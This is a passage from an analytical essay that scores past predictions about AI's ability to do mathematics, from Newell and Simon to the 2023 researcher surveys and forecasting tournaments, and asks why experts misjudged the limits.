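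Because of the squaring, forecasters do best by giving the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 20 percent chance, and says so, can expect a score of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. If she rounds down to zero, she can expect 0.2, and if she hedges by saying 50 percent, she will get 0.25.

A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Someone who gives 5 percent to each of 20 events, one of which happens, scores very badly on that event but has an excellent average of 0.0475 over all 20.

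### Three surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led three surveys that asked AI researchers when machines would reach various milestones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey. In 2016 the team wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them (21 percent) replied.

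Two of the 32 milestones were about contest or research mathematics. One was to "perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition", a contest for North American undergraduates. The other was to "routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems that are publishable in top mathematics journals today". The AI system had to come up with these theorems as well as prove them. Each milestone went to a random subset of respondents, so only 45 people answered the question about the Putnam and 31 answered the one about theorems.

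Half of the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of success. The others gave the chance of success within 10, 25 and 50 years. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50 percent at 33.8 years for the Putnam competition and 43.4 years for publishable theorems.

The team repeated the survey in 2022 and again in autumn 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which was about four times as large as the 2022 survey and covered six publication venues instead of two. The team received replies from 2,778 people, 15 percent of those it contacted, and about 250 estimates for each task.

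Respondents' median date for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people barely changed between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, but moved to 2047 in 2023. Dates for particular tasks moved less between 2022 and 2023, by an average of one year, and respondents gave later dates for 11 of the 32 repeated tasks.

The forecast dates for the mathematical milestones moved much earlier over the whole period. The median for publishable theorems was 22 years in 2023, which moved the date from about 2059 to about 2045. The 2023 respondents put only six tasks more than ten years away, and the Putnam competition was not one of them, so its date had moved from about 2050 to 2033 at the latest. Some AI researchers had begun to revise their views before 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a late 2019 survey of some of the 2016 respondents, who by then expected several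 near-term milestones sooner than before.

In 2023 Grace's team added a question about how long it would take AI to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median forecast was 27 years, longer than for any of the other 38 tasks.

| Task | Year of survey | Median date | Nearest achievement so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2016 | 2050 | Olympiad gold, July 2025; full marks, 2026 |
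| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2016 | 2059 | Unit distance conjecture disproved, May 2026 |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2023 | 2045 | Unit distance conjecture disproved, May 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 | 2050 | Navier–Stokes problem solved, September 2026 |

The olympiad is a different contest from the Putnam, for younger students, so the first comparison is only approximate. Gold is also a lower bar than the one in the forecast question, because dozens of contestants win gold each year. But in 2026 AI got full marks, which nobody can beat.

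The question about theorems is the hardest to settle. By October 2026 OpenAI's model was producing publishable results in bulk, which is routine enough for most purposes. But people had posed the problems, and the question required AI to think of the theorems as well, so on a strict reading the forecast is still open.

The forecast for the Millennium question is harder to defend. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than three years after the 2023 survey, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed two months later. The forecast was off by about 24 years. People may have steered the agents towards an outside force, and the Clay Institute has not awarded a prize, but neither objection would explain so large an error. The survey also counted a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could manage it within a year if it chose to. A task could therefore become feasible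 well before anyone did it, which makes the forecasts look slightly worse.

However, an early result does not by itself prove a median forecast wrong. A respondent who saw an even chance by 2050 may also have seen a 10 percent chance by 2030, and could fairly call the early result surprising but not impossible. That defence is weaker when every mathematical milestone is reached, or nearly reached, in the first third of the time to the median date.

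The medians also depend on how the team asked the question. In 2023, people asked for the probability by a fixed year put an even chance of machines doing everything 34 years away, while people asked for the year at a fixed probability put it 17 years away. Grace and colleagues weighted the two groups equally because they did not know which question gives better forecasts. They also warn that their respondents know about AI but have no special skill at forecasting. Even halving a median of 27 years would have given a date around 2037.

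### A gold medal by 2025

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 people made predictions about threats to humanity. Some were experts on those threats, and others were superforecasters, generalists with strong records of predicting events in many fields. The institute wanted to know whether participants who disagreed could persuade one another, and whether people who were good at short-term questions had distinctive views about long-term risks.

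AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent probability of this happening by then, and experts 8.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The Brier scores for these forecasts are about 0.95 and 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50 percent would have scored.

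In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both research the risks of advanced AI, argued about how soon AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano published both forecasts a few months later in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8 percent chance that an AI system built before the contest would be able to win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent, which Christiano eventually treated as exactly 16 percent.

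Christiano and Yudkowsky proposed to settle their disagreement in units of credibility instead of money. Christiano put the probability that an AI system would win gold at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16%, so a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky log₂(16/8) = 1 bit of credit. If no AI system won gold, Christiano would earn only log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit, because both men had expected that outcome. After an AI system won gold, Christiano's Brier score was about 0.85 and Yudkowsky's was 0.71, where lower is better. Yudkowsky was the better forecaster on this question, but he had also thought that gold was unlikely.

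Yudkowsky and Christiano had not fully agreed on the terms. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant a system that existed before the 2025 contest began. Christiano explained the difference on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?*, a prediction market where people bet play money. After the July 2025 results, he confirmed that the answer was yes.

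Christiano made a second forecast that held up, giving AI a 4 percent chance of solving the hardest problem in one of the four contests. This usually meant Problem 6, which the gold-medal systems of 2025 did not solve. AlphaProof solved Problem 6 in 2024, but that was an algebra problem, and Christiano's rule counted Problem 3 as the hardest that year because it was a combinatorics problem. AlphaProof did not solve Problem 3. Several commenters had warned him that "hardest" for people is not the same as hardest for machines, and expected programs to do well at geometry and some kinds of algebra but badly at unusual combinatorics problems.

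Christiano described his forecast as a test of an intuition about a field he had never worked in, and said that it reflected a few hours' thought. He also wrote down in advance what he would conclude if he was wrong, which made the result harder to dismiss afterwards. For example, he said a gold medal might raise his probability that AI would transform the world by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent.

Some people did better. One commenter on Christiano's post gave 30 percent, citing only intuition. Another reported betting the prediction market's price down from 58 to 40 percent soon after it opened, because he thought the bet was a bargain. If the price had stayed at 40 percent, it would have earned a Brier score of 0.36. But the market was new and had few traders, so the early price may have been partly luck.

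### Test scores in advance

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of how well AI models would do on MATH, a collection of short-answer contest problems that his research group had helped to create. In August 2021 the best model solved 6.9 percent of them. Steinhardt asked forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accuracy, to predict the best score at the end of June in each of the next four years.

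The forecasters predicted 12.7 percent for 2022 and just over 50 percent for 2025. Steinhardt wrote in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) that he had found the second figure surprisingly high. But on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecast fell due, Google published results for its model Minerva, which scored 50.3 percent. The progress that the forecasters expected to take four years had taken less than one.

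Before Google published Minerva, the best score was still about 7 percent. If Google had published it a day later, the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been slightly too high. The error in a forecast for a particular date can therefore depend heavily on luck, although the forecast for 2025 would have been too low either way.

Hypermind's website limited how wide a range of outcomes forecasters could allow for, which partly excuses them. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record and an interest in AI, which used a tool without this limit. Samotsvety gave about a 75 percent chance that models would still score no higher than 50.3 percent four years later, in 2026.

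Most AI researchers would probably have done worse than the forecasters. Steinhardt thought he was more optimistic about progress than the typical researcher, and the forecasters had been more optimistic than he was. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were too far beyond what models could do.

Steinhardt published his own forecast for the second year. The best score in June 2023 was 69.6 percent, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, so he had expected slightly more progress. *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt's review of that round (2023), finds that the forecasting website Metaculus was a little more optimistic than he was. The result fell well within the range of both forecasts. After one bad miss and some practice, forecasters were predicting MATH scores fairly accurately.

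The rules affected the result because they barred programs from using a calculator. By August 2023, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code had reached 84.3 percent. A commenter on Steinhardt's review argued that allowing code would spoil the test, since a short script can solve some contest problems by trying a thousand possibilities.

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters at first gave only a 5 percent chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55 percent. They had not noticed that Minerva had already scored 50.3 percent. They later raised their forecasts, but still gave the actual result a probability of only 9.3 percent, compared with 21.4 percent from the experts.

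The median forecast in a more recent survey was almost exactly right about a much harder test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses 421 people's predictions of the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025. The best score was 2 percent when the survey opened and 24 percent after OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3. The median forecast was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent.

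These forecasters were not typical AI researchers. Most had heard about the survey through a newsletter or social media, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Those who expected this to take longer did about as well on the survey's tests, or slightly better, so enthusiasm does not fully explain the group's success. The forecasters also had to look only a year ahead, and they had already seen news of a sudden jump in the score.

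### Litt's bet and Szegedy's dates

In March 2025 Daniel Litt, the Toronto mathematician who later helped verify the unit distance proof, made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, who helped create FrontierMath. Litt bet that by 2030 AI would not be able to write, on its own and at a cost comparable to that of human experts, papers as good as the best few of 2025. He offered three-to-one odds. He would pay three times as much if he lost as he would receive if he won, so his offer made sense only if he gave AI a chance of 25 percent or less.

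*Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper* (Besiroglu, 2025) sets out more detailed terms. The papers must be in number theory and good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*. Nobody may give the system detailed mathematical guidance, and it may use up to $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt is the judge. Traders in the page's prediction market have put AI's chances at 63 percent.

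Litt remained cautious after AI won olympiad gold that July. He asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was now clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He pointed out that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. Claude and Alpöge proved the hypothesis 16 months later. However, Litt had not given a probability, and he had allowed that some of the obstacles to AI doing research might soon disappear or already have disappeared. He may also have been right that a proof was not clearly on the horizon in July 2025.

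By February 2026, Litt had changed his mind. "I now expect to lose this bet," he wrote in an essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He thought he had misjudged even existing models, and that this had shown more in the tone of his comments than in their content. He no longer believed that anything mystical about mathematical research would prevent models from doing it, though he was still unsure of their ability to discover analogies. Two months later, he told Quanta Magazine for *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that AI was changing how mathematicians work even by solving easy problems.

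Litt revised his forecast before the unit distance conjecture was resolved and well before OpenAI's release of October 2026. That release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a number theory result that looks like a strong candidate for meeting Besiroglu's terms. If Litt decides that AI has won, his 25 percent forecast will have a Brier score of 0.5625, which is worse than a 50 percent forecast would score but better than any of the main forecasts of olympiad gold.

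In 2019 Christian Szegedy, a computer scientist then at Google, made the much bolder prediction that a computer would match or exceed the best human mathematicians at solving problems within ten years. In 2022 he brought the date forward to 2026, according to The New York Times (2023). As late as July 2026, after Claude had helped to refute the Jacobian conjecture, Fortune (2026) reported Kevin Buzzard's view that the result showed language models had the potential to eventually become such a "supermathematician".

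If Runge is right that AI systems are better than the best human mathematicians at proving theorems, Szegedy's revised forecast came true on time and his original one came true about three years early. GPT-6 Astra's failure on 66 of the 68 Erdős problems that Bloom selected is only weak evidence against this, because human mathematicians had not solved those problems either. Szegedy gave no probabilities for his dates, so they have no Brier score, but his was the closest of the dated forecasts about research mathematics described here.

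Another optimist gave a date that has not yet arrived. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind told Nature that he hoped AI and mathematicians could jointly win a Fields Medal "perhaps by 2030" (Castelvecchi, 2026). The International Mathematical Union awards the medals every four years, so the next opportunity is in 2030.

### Did the errors lean one way?

Most forecasts made from 2016 to 2022 underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, including those by researchers in the Grace surveys, both groups in the 2022 tournament, Christiano, Yudkowsky and the first MATH forecasters. Gowers, one of the optimists of 2000, also predicted a date decades too late. The clearest examples of forecasts that were too early come from the first years of AI, above all Newell and Simon's prediction that a computer would prove an important theorem by 1967. More recently, Steinhardt's second MATH forecast was slightly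 too high.

Counting the misses overstates the evidence for a bias, because many forecasts failed for the same reason. The gold medal of July 2025 counted against both groups in the tournament and against Christiano and Yudkowsky. Minerva likewise counted against the Hypermind forecast and the superforecasters' first answers about MATH.

Forecasters made similar mistakes about language. The tournament included MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY, a test of reading long texts. Superforecasters gave a probability of 7.2 percent to the result that models achieved on MMLU and 20.1 percent to the result on QuALITY, while experts gave 25 and 43.5 percent. Across MMLU, QuALITY, MATH and the olympiad, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts gave 24.6 percent.

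Forecasts on other AI questions erred in both directions. The researchers surveyed in 2016 put publishable theorems more than four decades away, but their median forecasts for two other tasks were much shorter. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee within 5.6 years, and a program with only 20 minutes of practice to beat human novices at half of a set of Atari games within 6.6 years. Both forecasts were too optimistic. More than seven years later, Grace and colleagues still listed both tasks among those that would require substantial progress.

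Steinhardt's forecasters were too optimistic about one of their four tests, which involved recognizing small pictures altered to fool the program. They underestimated progress on MMLU and, to a lesser extent, on recognizing actions in videos. The people who accurately predicted the 2025 FrontierMath score expected models to solve 62 percent of a set of computer security tasks, but the result was 82 percent. They overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, expecting 88 percent when the result was 80.9 percent. They also predicted that three leading AI companies would have combined annual revenue of $16 billion, about half the true figure. They greatly overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

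The experts' advantage in predicting AI progress did not extend to the tournament's climate questions. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, twice the superforecasters' figure and 60 times the actual amount. They had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but only their AI forecasts were more accurate as a result. Over all the questions the institute could score, the two groups were about equally accurate.

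Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the existing trend. Neither rule would have helped much with MATH in 2021, when researchers had tested only a few models and all of them did badly. Christiano likewise saw almost no trend to extend for the olympiad.

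## Why did well-informed experts misjudge the limits?

Luck and a shortage of data explain some of the errors in forecasts that gave a date. But assumptions about computers or mathematics, often unstated, led Dreyfus and Connes to rule out whole kinds of achievement, and led Newell and Simon to think a computer would prove an important theorem within ten years. The table gives the most likely assumption behind each of the main predictions.

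| Who and when | Prediction | Kind of claim | Likely assumption | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newell and Simon, 1957 | A computer will prove an important new theorem within ten years | Dated forecast | Methods that prove easy theorems will also prove hard ones | Refuted |
| Lucas, 1961 | No machine can be a complete model of a mind | In principle | People can see that a machine's Gödel sentence is true | Not testable |
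| Dreyfus, 1965 | Digital computers will make little headway in most of mathematics | Between practice and principle | Intuition cannot come from a program | Refuted |
| Lighthill, 1973 | No general-purpose learning system before 2000 | Dated forecast | Searches explode, and only people can supply the guidance | Came true |
| De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979 | Formal proof is impractical for serious mathematics | About practice | Formal proofs are too long, and people must read a proof to trust it | Refuted |
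| Penrose, 1989–96 | Mathematical understanding is not computable, and a robot could not talk intelligently about mathematics | In principle | Mathematicians can know that their methods are sound | Second part refuted, first not testable |
| Connes, 2000 | The Millennium Prize problems are "totally inaccessible to computers" | Apparently in principle | A computer only calculates | Refuted |
| Gowers, 2000 | Computers will transform pure mathematics by 2099 | Dated forecast | Much research applies known ideas to new problems | Came true early |
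| Wiles, 2016 | Proofs by computers will not give people the understanding they want | About understanding | Computers have no reason to keep a proof short | Standing |
| Szegedy, 2019, revised 2022 | A computer will match the best human problem solvers by 2026 | Dated forecast | Programs that learn will keep improving quickly | Came true, if Runge is right |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Even chance of solving something like a Millennium Prize problem by 2050 | Dated forecast | What is hardest for people will come last | About 24 years too late |
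| Tao, 2024 | FrontierMath problems will resist AI for several years | About practice | Models need training data close to the problem | Refuted |

Of the sceptics' predictions that had no deadline, Wiles's has held up best. Two weeks after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that extracting any human understanding from it had been very difficult, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the paper could help the field after "some serious re-writing". In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the paper's argument, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports. Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, so mathematicians may have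 two proofs to understand.

### Judging future machines by present ones

Alan Turing explained predictions of this kind before anyone in the table had made one. Under the heading "Arguments from Various Disabilities", Turing (1950) described critics who accept what machines can already do but insist that nobody will ever make one do X. His examples of X included enjoying strawberries and cream and doing "something really new".

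These critics rarely gave reasons, and Turing suspected that they were generalizing from experience without realizing it. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, each built for one narrow purpose and useless for anything slightly different, and concludes that all machines must be like that. Turing thought many of these limits came from small memories, because machines that could store even a thousand digits had been rare until recently. He compared the critics to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly.

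This fits some of the later sceptics very well. In *When machines do math*, published in The Indian Express, a mathematician recalls assuming, when ChatGPT was new, that language models could retrieve information but were incapable of original mathematical thinking. The writer suspects that many colleagues thought the same, and adds that the assumption "has not aged well". It fairly described the models they had seen, but they mistakenly applied it to all language models, much as Dreyfus had described the programs of 1965 well and then drawn a conclusion about digital computers in general.

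Turing also showed how to avoid the mistake. In 1842 Ada Lovelace had written that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had no evidence that the machine could originate anything, which is different from having evidence that no machine ever could. Petrov and colleagues kept to this distinction when reporting their olympiad results, but not when speculating about training methods.

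People can misjudge even existing models, because they see only the answers to questions someone has asked. According to Alberto's *The Month AI Conquered Math* (2026), Daniel Litt put current models at "about the level of a contest problem" in January 2026. By May an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture. In August OpenAI's model Astra proved that non-sofic groups exist, which settled a central question about infinite groups. Zvi reports that two models already on the market then proved the same result in their ordinary chat windows.

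Some sceptics similarly assumed that mathematicians would not change what they accepted as a proof. At a meeting described in Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *The future role of computers in mathematics*, Efim Zelmanov said he was pessimistic about machine-generated proofs because a proof is whatever all mathematicians consider to be one. De Millo and his colleagues had held a similar view. But by November 2026 enough mathematicians trusted Lean that they accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within days, though nobody had read it.

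Turing's diagnosis does not fit Lucas, whose argument covered every possible machine and did not depend on the ones he had seen. It does fit other sceptics, as well as optimists. Newell and Simon generalized from existing machines when they took a program's proofs of easy theorems as a sign that computers would soon prove hard ones.

### Can a machine that only calculates do mathematics?

The assumption that computers only calculate or check cases probably lay behind Connes's remark, and it reappeared in July 2026 as an explanation for a success. After Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg said that it "tells us essentially nothing", because there are many polynomials and checking them all is hard for people but not for machines (quoted in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*).

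Enumeration alone cannot explain the discovery. A polynomial of degree four in three variables has 35 coefficients, so a rule made of three such polynomials has 105. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10⁵⁰ rules, far too many for any computer to test. Either Claude or Alpöge must have had some idea of where to look. Blumberg was more convincing when he pointed out that finding one counterexample is a different task from proving a general theorem.

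Turing thought that mathematicians and philosophers were especially likely to underrate calculation because they tend to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. If that were true, working out the consequences would have no value.

Several results of 2026 show how much can remain to be worked out from existing ideas. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), Jonathan Keating says the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis combines many ideas that people had toyed with but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. Witten similarly remarked that ten mathematicians like Balaban could have finished the existence half of the Yang–Mills problem by the 1990s.

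The full Riemann hypothesis may be different. In March 2026, Tao said that mathematicians prize it partly because they are "pretty sure" it needs either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Nobody yet understands the proof well enough to say which it contains.

### The order of difficulty

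In 2023, AI researchers estimated how long it would be until AI could do each of 39 tasks, and they expected solving a long-standing mathematical problem to take the longest. Their ranking roughly matches how hard people find the tasks, but the order of difficulty may be different for machines.

Trust in the human ranking of difficulty had misled optimists in 1955. In their proposal for the Dartmouth meeting, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon hoped that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer towards machines that use language, form abstractions and solve problems that only people could then solve. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, find the proposal careful and well organized, and the four men knew that exhaustive search was inefficient. But computers could already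 do complicated mathematical work that only highly skilled people had done before, so there seemed to be no reason why understanding an English sentence, which any child can do, should be harder.

Abstract reasoning can take very little computation, while seeing and moving take a great deal. Researchers later called this observation Moravec's paradox. The computer Rochester had designed for IBM had 73,728 bits of memory, or about nine kilobytes.

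Sceptics also relied on the human ranking of difficulty. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago he and his most cautious colleagues expected plenty of warning before AI became dangerous. One sign would be AI solving Millennium Prize problems, which would be "the time to panic". They had assumed that AI would solve these problems only near the end of its development. Aaronson now says that he was wrong and asks himself every day why. He has no patience with people who denied that a result was possible and then, once it is achieved, say that nobody ever denied it.

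As late as May 2026, Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* described the Riemann hypothesis as a fortress that "AI was never expected to invade". In a comment reproduced in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected a solution in 2035. He thought the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". This testability probably explains why AI succeeded early in mathematics. Training by reward works best where a computer can check the answers, whereas a problem's fame reflects how long people have failed to solve it.

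Which tasks are hardest for a computer depends on the kind of program it runs, so reversing the human ranking of difficulty would not have worked either. Language models wrote fluent prose for years while failing at school arithmetic, which calculators had done easily.

### Theorems about the worst case

Some sceptics, such as Rabin and De Millo's group, cited correct theorems, but these concerned the hardest cases, not the statements that mathematicians usually care about.

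Armstrong and colleagues give another example of a theorem that seems to rule out more than it does. The computer scientist Bruce Edmonds used a mathematical result to argue that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. A program could still do better than any human in every situation a human will ever meet.

Armstrong and colleagues find that Lucas makes a related assumption, treating a computer program as an ideal reasoner that proves everything its axioms allow. A real program has limited time and makes mistakes, as people do. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest weakening the argument to a testable claim, that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI. If Aaronson is right that current models discuss themselves and Gödel's theorem better than most people, that claim has not held up.

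Experts could also be wrong about the limit itself. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time any computer needs to solve certain logic problems grows exponentially with their size in the worst case. Many researchers had assumed this for years and derived other limits from it. In October 2026 OpenAI released a disproof, which according to Hindustan Times reopens questions in fields from computational biology to database management. No one had proved the hypothesis, whereas Fischer and Rabin had proved their bound for Presburger arithmetic, which still stands.

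### What mathematicians notice when they think

Feferman saw no general rules behind a mathematician's insight, and Dreyfus took a similar view of chess players. Both were right that people cannot state such rules, but it doesn't follow that no program can produce the same behaviour.

Turing had already answered an argument of this form. He agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every situation, since even traffic lights might show red and green together by mistake. But he distinguished the rules people consciously follow from the laws of nature that govern their behaviour. A mathematician may have no conscious rule for choosing a lemma, even if their brain chooses it by a process that a computer could simulate.

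Introspection misled the Dartmouth group in the opposite direction, toward overconfidence. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the group's members understood certain concepts informally and could capture part of that understanding in a formal model, so they seemed convinced that they could capture all of it.

### Clarke's rule about elderly scientists

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke offered a simpler explanation, that too much knowledge could clog the imagination. In *Hazards of Prophecy* (1962), a chapter reproduced on the website Fabius Maximus, he states his well-known law that if a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is possible, "he is almost certainly right", but if he says it is impossible, "he is very probably wrong".

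Arthur C. Clarke distinguished failures of nerve from failures of imagination. In a failure of nerve, the critic has all the relevant facts but refuses to accept what they imply, as when Simon Newcomb "proved" that people could not fly. A failure of imagination is more forgivable, because the vital facts are still undiscovered. In 1835, the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that we could never know the chemical composition of the stars. Within decades, scientists had determined it by analysing starlight with the spectroscope. Clarke faulted Comte only for not allowing that something like the spectroscope might turn up, not for failing to foresee it.

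Most of the sceptics in the table resemble Comte. Nobody in 1965 or 1973 could have known that training a large neural network on text would produce a program that proves theorems. Lighthill protected himself by refusing to speculate beyond 2000. Reasoning models already existed when Tao made his FrontierMath prediction in November 2024, but the best of them solved almost none of the problems, so it would be harsh to call his caution a failure of nerve.

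Age explains very little. Clarke joked that "elderly" in mathematics means over thirty, but that would include Gowers, who was 36 when he wrote his optimistic essay. By the usual definition, Connes at 53 and Penrose at 58 come closer to fitting Clarke's rule, but Lucas and Dreyfus were in their thirties. Irving Kaplansky was in his seventies when Wos reported Kaplansky's forecast for 2060, which turned out to be too cautious.

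The law also looks more accurate than it is, because events can refute a claim that something is impossible but never a claim that it is possible. So in almost any collection of old predictions without deadlines, all the definite failures will be claims of impossibility, whatever the ages of the people who made them. Yet scientists of any age are right when they say that nobody will build a perpetual motion machine.

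### Are experts any good at predicting AI?

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onwards, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. None of these was specifically about mathematics. Armstrong turned each one into a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year with a 50 percent chance if there was one.

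The predicted dates were often fifty years apart. A third of the supposed experts' predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, whenever they were made. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also rejected the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy fell within five years of it.

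Armstrong and Sotala's most striking finding was that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* showed that this finding rested on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. They had mistaken a column recording how people reached their predictions for one identifying experts. Some people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. The 2014 paper repeats the finding from the same data, so its comparison is also unreliable.

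Armstrong compared the groups again with a better classification. Among people working specifically on human-level AI, 54 percent of predictions put it 10 to 25 years away. The figure was 27 percent for other AI researchers, 47 percent for futurists and 13 percent for everyone else. So the groups do differ, but perhaps mainly because people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to work on it. We can't tell from the data which group was more accurate.

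Armstrong and Sotala's explanation for poor forecasts, a lack of feedback, does not depend on the faulty comparison. Research on expertise suggests that experts do best when they make the same kind of judgment repeatedly and quickly find out whether they were right. People who predict human-level AI decades ahead get almost no such feedback. Feedback may also explain why forecasters became more accurate about the MATH test after its first annual result.

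Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished grind, which is progress that comes from enough work and money, from insight, which needs an unexpected idea. Grind is fairly predictable. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis. They thought mathematicians seldom predict when such problems will be solved because they know how hard that is. But people can't always tell beforehand whether a problem needs grind or insight. If Keating and Witten are right about quasi-Riemann and Yang–Mills, some problems that seemed to need an insight actually needed a great deal of skilled work.

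In their 2014 paper, Armstrong and colleagues call Dreyfus an intelligent outsider who was often "right for the right reasons", especially about the trouble that ambiguity would cause for computers. In their view, his main mistake was to push his predictions to extremes. They think a reasonable person in 1965 would have found him implausible, because he had no expertise in AI and contradicted those who did. They do not recommend believing outsiders in general, since most outsiders' predictions are wrong. But they think AI researchers should at least have accepted that Dreyfus might be right and watched for the pattern of early success and later disappointment that he described.

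This verdict now looks a little generous. In 2014, computers' difficulty with ambiguous language was still good evidence for Dreyfus. He was right that programs with fixed definitions would fail to handle ambiguity, but language models, which run on digital computers, now handle it well.

### What a list of failed predictions leaves out

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44 failed predictions about AI by 30 people, up to August 2026, and only two of them were too pessimistic. It includes only predictions whose deadline has passed, which excludes anyone who said "never", because they set no deadline. Collections of overtaken impossibility claims like Connes's leave out the optimists in the same way, so neither kind of list can show how often sceptics or optimists are right.

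Doubts that proved correct are also easy to forget. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, psychologists and mathematicians, including Richard Bellman, heavily criticized Simon's 1957 talk. Those who doubted his ten-year deadline were right, but writers still quote Simon and rarely quote his critics. Armstrong and colleagues also mention evidence that people who publish predictions may not be typical of their field. When Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most expected human-level AI to arrive after 2014, much later than the well-known forecasts of the time predicted.

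Many mathematicians made no prediction, and their later recollections are a poor substitute. Psychologists have found that people tend to misremember their past predictions as more accurate than they were. The Indian Express writer's admission is more credible because it goes against this tendency, but the writer was only guessing about colleagues.

People can also forget a prediction's exact wording. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Buzzard asked in *Will computers prove theorems?* whether in ten years a person could type in the Riemann hypothesis, press a button and get a correct proof. He guessed not. Alpöge guided Claude, so it is not clear that anyone has yet done what Buzzard described, and it would be careless to count his guess as a failure. In the same paper he thought it possible that machines would be giving mathematicians ideas by then, and they now are.

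The table would also have looked different if it had been compiled earlier. In 2020 Conversable Economist judged that the world was still some distance from the future that Simon and Newell had predicted. Suppose someone had predicted every January from 1958 to 2026 that no computer would solve one of the most famous open problems that year. They would have been right 68 times and wrong once, not counting the four-colour theorem, for which people devised the proof. The sceptics' advice was good for a mathematician deciding what to work on in 1980 or 2000.

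### Better reasons, or a different temperament?

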